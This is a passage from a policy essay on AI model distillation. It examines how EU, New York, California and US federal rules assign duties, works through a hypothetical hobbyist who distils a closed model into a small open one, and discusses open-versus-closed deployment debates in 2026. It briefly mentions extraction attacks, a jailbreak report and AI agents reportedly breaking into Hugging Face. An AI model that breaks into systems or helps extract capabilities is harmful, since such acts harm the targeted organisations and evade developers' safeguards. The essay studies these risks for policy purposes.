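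Calabresi suggested that when nobody can identify the least-cost avoider, the cost should fall on the party that can most easily pay others to take precautions, because that party will then have a reason to find out who should act. For distillation, that is probably the closed developers, who are few, well funded and already in contact with each other. They also have the large set of frontier-model answers that an open developer needs for a realistic test. An open developer that tries to collect such a set now might break the provider's terms and lose its account, and every improvement in the API's defenses makes collection harder. Closed developers could remove this obstacle by running the tests themselves on weights that an open developer lends them before release.

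## How laws and company policies assign the risk now

None of the main American or European rules explicitly requires a closed developer to run such tests. Most of these rules apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power. That criterion is poorly suited to distillation, because a distiller gets some of the benefit of the teacher's training without repeating all of that computation.

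A hypothetical case shows who has a duty under each rule. An open developer publishes a base model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. At about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, training takes about $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A hobbyist then buys 5,000 answers of about 1,000 tokens each from a closed model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. He pays under his own name and trains the base model on the answers, which takes about $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The distilled model can help with a hazardous task, and he posts it online. A real model this small might not become very dangerous, but it is small enough to fall below every legal threshold.

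### The one-third test in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than $10^{23}$ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Its provider must document it and have a policy for complying with European copyright law, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, which its provider must also assess and reduce.

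The open developer in the case therefore owes nothing under these provisions. Many of the models that people actually distil into are bigger. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, the model used in the Shanghai project, on about 18 trillion tokens. By the same arithmetic, that training took roughly $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, enough to trigger the basic duties but not the presumption of systemic risk.

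The hobbyist also avoids a provider's obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Here, that third is $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about 67,000 times what the hobbyist used. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives fixed thresholds, which he is even further below: a third of $10^{23}$ operations for general-purpose models and a third of $10^{25}$ for those with systemic risk.

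Counting the computing power used to generate the answers would not change this. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, among the activities that count towards a model's training compute. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the closed model uses a trillion parameters per token, writing five million tokens takes $10^{19}$ operations, about 40 times as much as the hobbyist's training run. Even with that added, his total is less than 1/1,500 of the threshold. The recital could matter to a company that collects hundreds of billions of tokens.

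The recital covers the compute used to generate the data but doesn't mention the compute used to train the model that generated it. If that training compute also counted, the hobbyist's total would immediately exceed $10^{26}$ operations, and so would the total for someone who distils the same teacher into a harmless PDF converter.

Computing power may not be the only test. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* says the core question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and treats the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. A model that has gained a hazardous skill might meet that description after very little training. The Commission's FAQ is hard to reconcile with this reading. The guidelines are also non-binding, though Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* expects them to guide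 enforcement. Action against the hobbyist is therefore possible but unlikely, especially since his base model falls below the general-purpose threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a modifier who does become a provider has duties only for the modification.

Orrick adds that the one-third compute test applies only to downstream actors. When the original provider trains its own model further, the law treats the result as the same model. So an open developer that distils a closed model into its own earlier release can't use the test to avoid responsibility for the result.

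Only the closed developer has a significant EU duty in this case, because its model was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission says systemic risks include risks to fundamental rights and safety, and risks from losing control of the model. A cautious company could read "safety" to include what other models learn from its outputs, but a less cautious one could assess only how people use its own model and argue that it had complied.

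### New York and California

New York came close to explicitly regulating distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the act defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or a model made by distilling a frontier model. Distilling meant using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

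Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed on March 27, 2026 removed the distillation clause and the $100 million condition. The final law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The base model and the hobbyist's training together come to about one two-thousandth of that threshold.

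The original clause would not have covered the hobbyist either. The 2025 law placed its duties on "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. His model might have counted as a frontier model if its capabilities were similar enough to the teacher's, but he would not have counted as a large developer. The amendment made a difference only for big companies that distil. The original law could have regulated such a company as a frontier developer for a model that was cheap to train, and would have barred it from deploying the model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments dropped this prohibition for everyone, along with a requirement for annual independent audits.

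California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York copied its definition of a frontier model almost word for word. California also counts the computing operations used in fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can push a model over the law's compute threshold. The law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. When a small model is trained on a frontier model's outputs, the operations used to train the frontier model don't count toward the small model's total.

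The closed developer is again the only party with duties. California and New York both require it to publish a report when it launches a frontier model. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk and regularly send summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use to the state. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

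These duties probably don't cover the case. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident has to involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. In the case, the help came from the distilled model, which isn't a frontier model. The frontier model only answered questions its developer considered safe.

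SB 53 excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. A lawyer for the victims could argue that several thousand answers from a much stronger model are a material contribution. If that argument succeeded, the exclusion would not apply, but the lawyer would still have to show that the frontier model itself gave the dangerous help.

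### Federal measures

The US government has mostly treated distillation as a wrong that foreigners commit against American companies. On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists the memorandum's four commitments: the government would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate against distillation campaigns, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum offers developers of closed models this help without imposing any duties on them.

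The main bill is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), which Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced in the House on April 15. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 after a session on April 22. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* said Congress might attach it to the annual defense bill. It was apparently still not law on November 15, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it.

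As introduced, the bill would penalize "model extraction attacks", in which someone extracts a closed model's capabilities without authorization to build or improve another model. The attack must involve getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid using outputs to train another model. The government could infer that purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the requests. It would publish a list of the attackers and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The president could also freeze their American assets. Information sharing by closed developers would be voluntary.

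The bill's effect on the hobbyist would depend mostly on his nationality. It applies only to foreign persons, so an American would face no penalty under it. A German who did the same thing could become an "entity of concern", because that term includes any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, whichever country he lives in. The government would be unlikely to pursue someone who bought 5,000 answers, but the bill's wording applies regardless of the number of answers or whether the distilled model is dangerous.

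The AI model theft bill depends heavily on the closed developer's contract. A distiller who complies with the terms is exempt, no matter how hazardous the distilled model is. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill in general but objects that its definition is too broad and relies too much on violations of terms of service. This is a serious flaw, because a private company could change whether the same conduct is punishable by editing its terms. But the organization doubts that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are enough to stop large state-linked campaigns.

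Some of the burden would fall on companies that took no part in the distillation. Just Security warns that cloud providers and other intermediaries would have to screen their customers, and that freezing a sanctioned company's assets would raise hard questions for American businesses that have built products on its open-weight models. Open developers who don't distil have no duties under the bill.

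Later measures follow the same pattern:

| Measure | Status | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11, section 4(c) | Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Defense, energy and intelligence agencies, which must form partnerships with willing companies against malicious distillation |
| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Introduced August 5, in the Senate Banking Committee | The government, which would act against foreign distillers |
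| AI Cyber Defense Act | House bill reported October 22 | The standards agency NIST, which would write voluntary guidance |

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) suggests that the partnerships could include shared intelligence, simulated attacks and help with vetting staff. The Senate bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, has sponsors from both parties. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) says the bill is meant to deter foreign actors from stealing the proprietary capabilities of American AI companies.

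The AI Cyber Defense Act comes closest to setting a standard for closed developers. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, explains that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open models, then write voluntary standards for preventing attacks from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. A court in a negligence case might treat even voluntary standards as evidence of what a careful provider does. But standards designed to stop attacks from those four countries would do little about hobbyists in the United States.

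### Fedasiuk's line between distillation and fraud

On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft". Two weeks later, Fedasiuk (2026) argued in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the United States should be ready to sanction Chinese labs for industrial-scale fraud, but not for distillation itself. He thinks the government already has the legal powers to impose sanctions for fraud.

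Fedasiuk argues for leaving distillation alone. He thinks nobody could enforce a ban, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's outputs into training data. If closed developers did make their models impossible to distil, he argues, two or three frontier companies would gain at everyone else's expense. Like Lambert, he thinks people overrate distillation's part in China's progress. He credits DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects that ending distillation attacks would slow Chinese companies but not stop them.

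Fedasiuk's rule is narrower than the House bill's. Someone who pays honestly but breaks a clause against training other models has committed no fraud, so Fedasiuk would not sanction him, while the bill could if he were foreign. Fedasiuk's rule is better trade policy because it penalizes conduct that most people already consider wrong. It doesn't address the danger of the finished model, and wasn't meant to, so the hobbyist would be free to make his hazardous model and post it.

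*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the US government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List for distillation.

### What would give the other parties a duty

In the original case, none of these laws imposes a specific duty on the open developer or the hobbyist, though ordinary negligence law might still apply to them. Changing one fact at a time shows which facts the rules depend on.

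| Change to the case | What follows |
|---|---|
| The base model took more than $10^{23}$ operations | The open developer owes the basic EU duties |
| The distiller uses more than a third of the compute of such a base model | The distiller becomes an EU provider, for the modification only |
| The finished model took more than $10^{26}$ operations in all | New York's and California's rules for frontier models apply |
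| The distiller is foreign and breaks terms that forbid training other models | Public listing and possible sanctions, if H.R. 8283 passes |
| The distilled model turns out to be ten times as dangerous | No clear change, except possibly under the EU's core test |

The last row is the most worrying because danger is the reason to impose a duty. Lawmakers chose computing power as a threshold because developers can measure it before a model exists, while measuring danger requires expensive tests after training. Computing power is also a reasonable guide to the capability of models trained from scratch, but it is much less reliable when a small training run can transfer skill from a model that cost thousands of times more to train.

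Moving the open developer to China would not help much either. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that China's rules for generative AI covered both open and closed models, but focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

### Terms that forbid rival models

Company rules affect the hobbyist more directly than laws do. If he has broken the closed model developer's terms against building competing language models, the developer can close his account or sue him for breach of contract.

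But the hobbyist owes this duty to the company, which can waive it, and its purpose is to prevent competition. A dangerous model that doesn't compete with the company's products might not break the terms. The terms also don't bind anyone who downloads the hobbyist's model and trains it further.

The House bill would strengthen these terms without changing their purpose. Its definition requires a specific prohibition on training "another AI model", so terms that forbid training only competing models might not satisfy it. If they don't, developers of closed models would have a reason to broaden their terms, which could expose many harmless foreign customers to sanctions.

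### Safeguards that depend on what rivals release

AI companies use safety frameworks to explain how they will test their models and what safeguards they will apply. These frameworks deal with danger more directly than terms of service do, but they are voluntary. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They also found that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework.

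Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because of what a competitor has done. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar option, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. This is a marginal-risk argument that includes the competitor's model in the baseline.

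The clause works badly if the competitor distilled its model from the developer's own. Suppose a closed model causes 3 units of harm with strict safeguards and 8 with loose ones, so loosening them adds 5. A competitor then trains on the closed model's outputs and publishes an open-weight model that refuses nothing and causes 10 units of harm. Because people who want to misuse AI can now use the open model, loosening the closed model's safeguards adds only 1. The closed developer can correctly report a small marginal risk, even though its own outputs helped create the open model's 10 units of harm.

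If a developer relaxes its safeguards after a competitor's release, the next distiller may be able to collect better training material, which Z.ai reportedly couldn't get from Fable 5. The next open model may then be more dangerous, which would justify relaxing the safeguards again. OpenAI's conditions could stop this cycle if the company counts future distillation as part of the overall risk. The promise to stay more protective than the competitor helps little, because almost any safeguards are stronger than those of an open model that refuses nothing.

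Terms of service let a closed developer stop a rival from copying the skill in its model's outputs, but once the rival has copied it, these clauses treat the skill as an outside fact that lowers the closed developer's own obligations.

A simple remedy would be to exclude from the baseline any rival capability that probably came from the developer's own outputs. But the developer could then have to keep refusing API requests that a freely available dangerous model already answers, which would prevent little harm while honest customers still had legitimate requests refused by mistake. A better clause would let the developer relax those refusals but require it to keep its defenses against distillation, which limit what the next open model can learn.

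Such a clause would also remove the need to prove which teacher model the competitor used. The developer would keep its defenses in every case, and would have no reason to deny that a dangerous open model was distilled from its own.

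## Restricting open weights or trusting closed APIs: which case distillation weakens

Distillation can be used to support two opposite arguments about AI policy. Supporters of open weights can argue that the danger comes from the closed model's outputs, so governments should leave open releases alone. Critics of the closed companies can argue that others can copy a model's skills through its API, so keeping its parameters private protects the public less than those companies claim. Whether either argument works depends on the skill and on facts that changed within 2026.

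### The wrong-target argument

The argument against restricting open releases has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The base model is not dangerous as released.
2. It becomes dangerous only when someone trains it on a closed model's outputs.
3. Closed developers can keep those outputs away from distillers.
4. Restricting the release therefore aims at the wrong target.

Premise 1 holds for many open-weight models but not for GLM-5.3. It could already build complete exploits when Z.ai released its weights, so nobody needed to distil that ability into it first.

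Premise 2 fails if the distiller has another good source of training material, such as outputs that companies have already collected. The six Chinese companies that the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse of distillation could keep training on what they already have even if every American API closed. A hobbyist probably can't get their files, but he can download the models they trained and use those as teachers. For hacking, he could use GLM-5.3, which has been available since August 28. Some American companies also sell training material directly to Chinese developers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) mentions a Forbes estimate that data-labeling firms earn about $500 million a year this way. Two congressional committees cite that estimate without confirming it.

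Premise 3 is partly true, since closed developers have become good at protecting hidden reasoning but can't easily withhold ordinary answers.

The conclusion is too strong even if all three premises are true. If building the dangerous model requires both the base model and the teacher's outputs, withholding either would prevent it. The premises show only that guarding the API would work, and perhaps that it would burden honest users less than restricting the release would.

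A failed premise does not automatically justify restriction either. If a distiller can already download a good open teacher and a dozen suitable base models, withholding one more ordinary base model prevents almost nothing. The release worth restricting would be the next open model good enough to teach other models something dangerous.

### The leak argument

The argument against trusting closed APIs runs as follows:

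1. Closed deployment is safer because the developer can refuse requests, watch customers and withdraw the model.
2. These controls protect the public only while the dangerous skill stays inside the closed model.
3. Distillation carries the skill into models that the developer doesn't control.
4. Closed deployment therefore buys less safety than its defenders claim.

Premise 1 is sound. Premise 2 is too strong, because the controls still block direct misuse. Anyone the closed model refuses has to distil a model or wait for someone else to do it, and many would-be attackers lack the skill or patience.

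The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on general tests but was far behind them at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the weak hacking results as support for the allegation that Moonshot distilled Claude. If distillation copies general skill better than hacking skill, then it leaks less of what closed developers most need to contain. But Kimi K3 could be just as weak at hacking if Moonshot had never used Claude and had put little effort into training that skill. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced a month later, was much better at exploits, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that came from American models.

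A rough calculation shows how much the leak matters. Let $h$ be the monthly harm if anyone can use a dangerous skill without safeguards, $a$ the monthly harm that occurs despite a closed model's safeguards, and $L$ the number of months before an open model has the same skill. Closed deployment then avoids harm of

$$(h - a) \times L$$

Suppose $h$ is 10 and $a$ is 1, and that open developers would take 12 months to catch up without distillation and 6 with it. Keeping the model closed then avoids 108 units of harm in the first case and 54 in the second. Losing half the benefit is serious, but the remaining half still counts in favor of closed deployment. If each new dangerous skill appears first in a closed model, the public gets six months of protection each time.

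Nobody knows what the lag would be without distillation. If Nathan Lambert is right that distillation is not the major factor in Chinese companies' progress, the lag might be only slightly longer than it is now, and closed deployment would have lost little to distillation. The calculation also assumes that $h$ stays the same. If defenders use the delay to repair their software, an open model will do less harm when it arrives, so the delay has some value after it ends.

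### How many months open models are behind

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it:

$$L = D - T(S)$$

where $D$ is the open model's release date, $S$ its score, and $T(S)$ the date on which a closed model first scored at least $S$. A snapshot from June 17 by yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this to a general index of AI ability. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

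Epoch AI, a research group, publishes estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in its series *Open-weight models*. The latest, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 16), by Barry and Jaeho Lee, estimates that GLM-5.3 is about as good at hacking as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. Other groups' estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

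| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open models in general | About 3 |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, a range of skills | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models, a range of skills | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, a range of skills | 3.4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
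| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

The choice of test may account for much of the spread. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by roughly 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model will do on an unfamiliar task.

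The best current estimate is six to seven months for hacking and roughly four to eight months for general ability. None of the estimates in the table covers biological weapons skills, where a distilled model might do the most harm.

Kimi K3 shows that a model can be weeks behind in one area and many months behind in another. On Artificial Analysis' general index, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only two newer American models, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Chamber quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's view that this overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. He may be right about general work, but Kimi K3's hacking results were many months behind.

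A short lag also doesn't mean an open model is nearly as good as the current frontier. When GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, it scored 51 on the general index, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60. In July, AISI warned that it couldn't use its estimate to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

By September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic considered GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate is less alarming if measured back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, since it then puts the model level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both assessments can be true, because a model can match Mythos Preview at one dangerous task while scoring lower across many hacking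 tests. For a defender worried about exploits, five months is the safer number to plan around.

### What defenders can do with the delay

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before most other people could use anything similar. Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is good evidence that even a few months' delay can be valuable, although finding a flaw doesn't protect anybody until users install the fix. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers too, so defenders have to use some of the delay to get fixes to users faster.

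The delay also helps mainly those who have access to the closed model. In the July industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted, the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can then fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

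Papadatos is probably right about hospitals. But the example counts against relying on closed models alone, since a defender without access to the best closed model may need an open one. Any benefit closed deployment gets from the lag depends on how many defenders the developer allows to use the model.

### When both cases weaken together

Evidence against closed APIs isn't necessarily evidence for open weights, or vice versa. The table below shows how distillation would likely affect each case under different conditions.

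| Conditions | Case for restricting open weights | Case for trusting closed APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Only a closed teacher works, and its defenses keep distillers from getting enough outputs | Weaker | Mostly intact |
| Only a closed teacher works, and distillers quickly get enough outputs | Stronger | Weaker |
| Data already collected or an open teacher is enough | Weaker for ordinary base models, stronger for new open teachers | Weaker for that skill |
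| Distilled models lack the dangerous skill, or arrive after defenders have prepared | Weaker | Mostly intact |

Both cases weaken in the third row. Once a capable open teacher model is in circulation, neither an API's defenses nor restrictions on an ordinary base model can contain the teacher's skill. This appears to be true now of hacking at GLM-5.3's level. It may not be true of more advanced hacking, because the best closed models were still some months ahead in October.

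Distillation weakens the case for trusting closed APIs as they are, but strengthens the case for controlling them more tightly. A developer can't cite its private parameters as proof of safety while distillers are collecting the outputs they need to train their own models. The same evidence justifies requiring the developer to monitor bulk collection of outputs and to test what other models learn from them.

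Distillation can also strengthen the case for both filtering the base model and monitoring the API, when either would fail alone but the two would work together.

### The June suspension

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the order as covering foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States," which included some of Anthropic's own employees. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer late that evening to make sure it complied.

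The reported reason was concern about China's access to Mythos 5, not distillation. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the White House became worried after Amazon sent the government a report describing a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that allowed dangerous use of the model. Officials were therefore reacting mainly to direct misuse, which a closed API is supposed to prevent.

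Within days of Washington making America's newest closed models unavailable, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a strong Chinese open-weight model that was already in yaroslavvb's snapshot on June 17. The suspension probably still had some effect, because GLM-5.2 couldn't replace what Anthropic had withdrawn. CAISI found it less capable at hacking than Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that was already public, so an attacker who lost access to Mythos 5 would have found GLM-5.2 a poor substitute, though it may have been good enough for many honest customers.

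The suspension supports the first premise of the leak argument, since Anthropic could withdraw both models in an evening and Z.ai can never do the same with GLM-5.2. It also stopped distillers from collecting new answers from the two models while it lasted. But it did not affect the answers they had already collected, or GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already trained.

The suspension was an extremely harmful way to stop distillation, because every honest customer lost access too, including anyone using the models for defense. The letter's signatories value open weights partly because organizations that use them don't depend on a single provider. The suspension is a concrete example of the risk of that dependence, since a provider that withdraws a dangerous model also cuts off its honest customers.

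### The July dispute

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and released the weights on July 27. Much of the dispute over restricting Chinese models took place between those dates, when people outside Moonshot could use Kimi K3 only as a service. Even then, American officials couldn't stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights and could only limit what Americans did with them.

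SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List the year before. By July 24, after Bessent's threat of sanctions and Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot, Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) called it almost certain that Washington would add some Chinese companies to the list. Uren thought the administration wanted to protect investment in American frontier models. Beijing, meanwhile, was considering export limits on its own open-weight models.

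Officials used distillation mainly as evidence of theft, which doesn't fit well with the safety case for restricting open weights. If Kimi K3 got much of its ability from Claude, as Kratsios alleged, then a closed API failed to prevent the copying, which supports the leak argument. But the copying doesn't show that Kimi K3 is more dangerous than an equally capable model that Moonshot trained by itself. Sanctions might deter future distillation, but keeping Americans from using Kimi K3 wouldn't remove the ability it already has.

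Supporters of open weights didn't make full use of distillation in their arguments either. More than 230 companies and organizations have signed the industry letter, according to *Responsibility follows control*. The signatories defended distillation as a common technique, which answers the charge of theft, but they didn't add that a base model might be safe until someone trains it on a closed model's outputs. In response to the risks of open weights in general, they cited the benefits to defenders and customers.

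Dario Amodei's proposals come closest to accepting part of both arguments, since they would control both industrial-scale distillation and dangerous releases. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the dispute as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. That fairly describes the debate in July, when both camps spent more effort on ownership and competition than on whether a distilled model would be dangerous.

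### The House chairmen's report

On November 20, 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The chairmen had cited distillation as a concern when they opened the investigation in April (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026).

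The chairmen use this finding to argue against depending on Chinese models. They warn of a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap telecom equipment Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They also argue that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking. That claim is too strong for hacking in general, because five weeks earlier Barry estimated the gap at six to seven months. It is more convincing for building exploits, where GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up with Mythos Preview in about five months.

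The case studies show how hard it can be to trace a model once people build on it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny, the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base. If a company can hide the base model of a commercial product, an anonymous distiller should be able to hide which model he distilled.

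Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and would require better records of which models companies use. They also recommend sharing threat information, strengthening defenses and punishing illicit extraction. They therefore want controls on both Chinese open models and access to American closed ones. The restrictions on use would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers but wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a base model and distilling into it.

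### What a ban would involve

The chairmen stopped short of proposing a total government ban on open-weight models. In *Where the Weight Lies*, a November article for the legal site Lawfare written with Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, Meyers (2026) asks what such a ban would look like, whether it could work, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on.

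Whether a ban could work depends on which companies it would bind. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban could work without catching every copy. Most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. Khawam (2026) argues in Lawfare's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

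A ban on open weights would work better against distillation into large base models than into small ones. Someone who wants to retrain GLM-5.3 needs more computing power than most people own and would probably have to rent it from a company that could refuse. Someone with an eight-billion-parameter model can train it at home from a copy saved years ago. The ban also wouldn't stop distillers abroad who rent servers outside the country.

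Much of the burden of restricting open weights would fall on honest users. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though the company could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices.

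The House chairmen recommend an American open-weight initiative because they would rather replace Chinese models than leave companies without open ones. In a comparison they reviewed, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models. A successful initiative would reduce the dependence on Chinese models that worries them, but it would also give distillers a better base model and a better open teacher model. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed frontier models for hacking risk, but according to The Next Web, it reportedly doesn't cover open models so far. Unless that changes, the federal government could help pay for a powerful open model without checking what it can do after distillation or what other models could learn from it.
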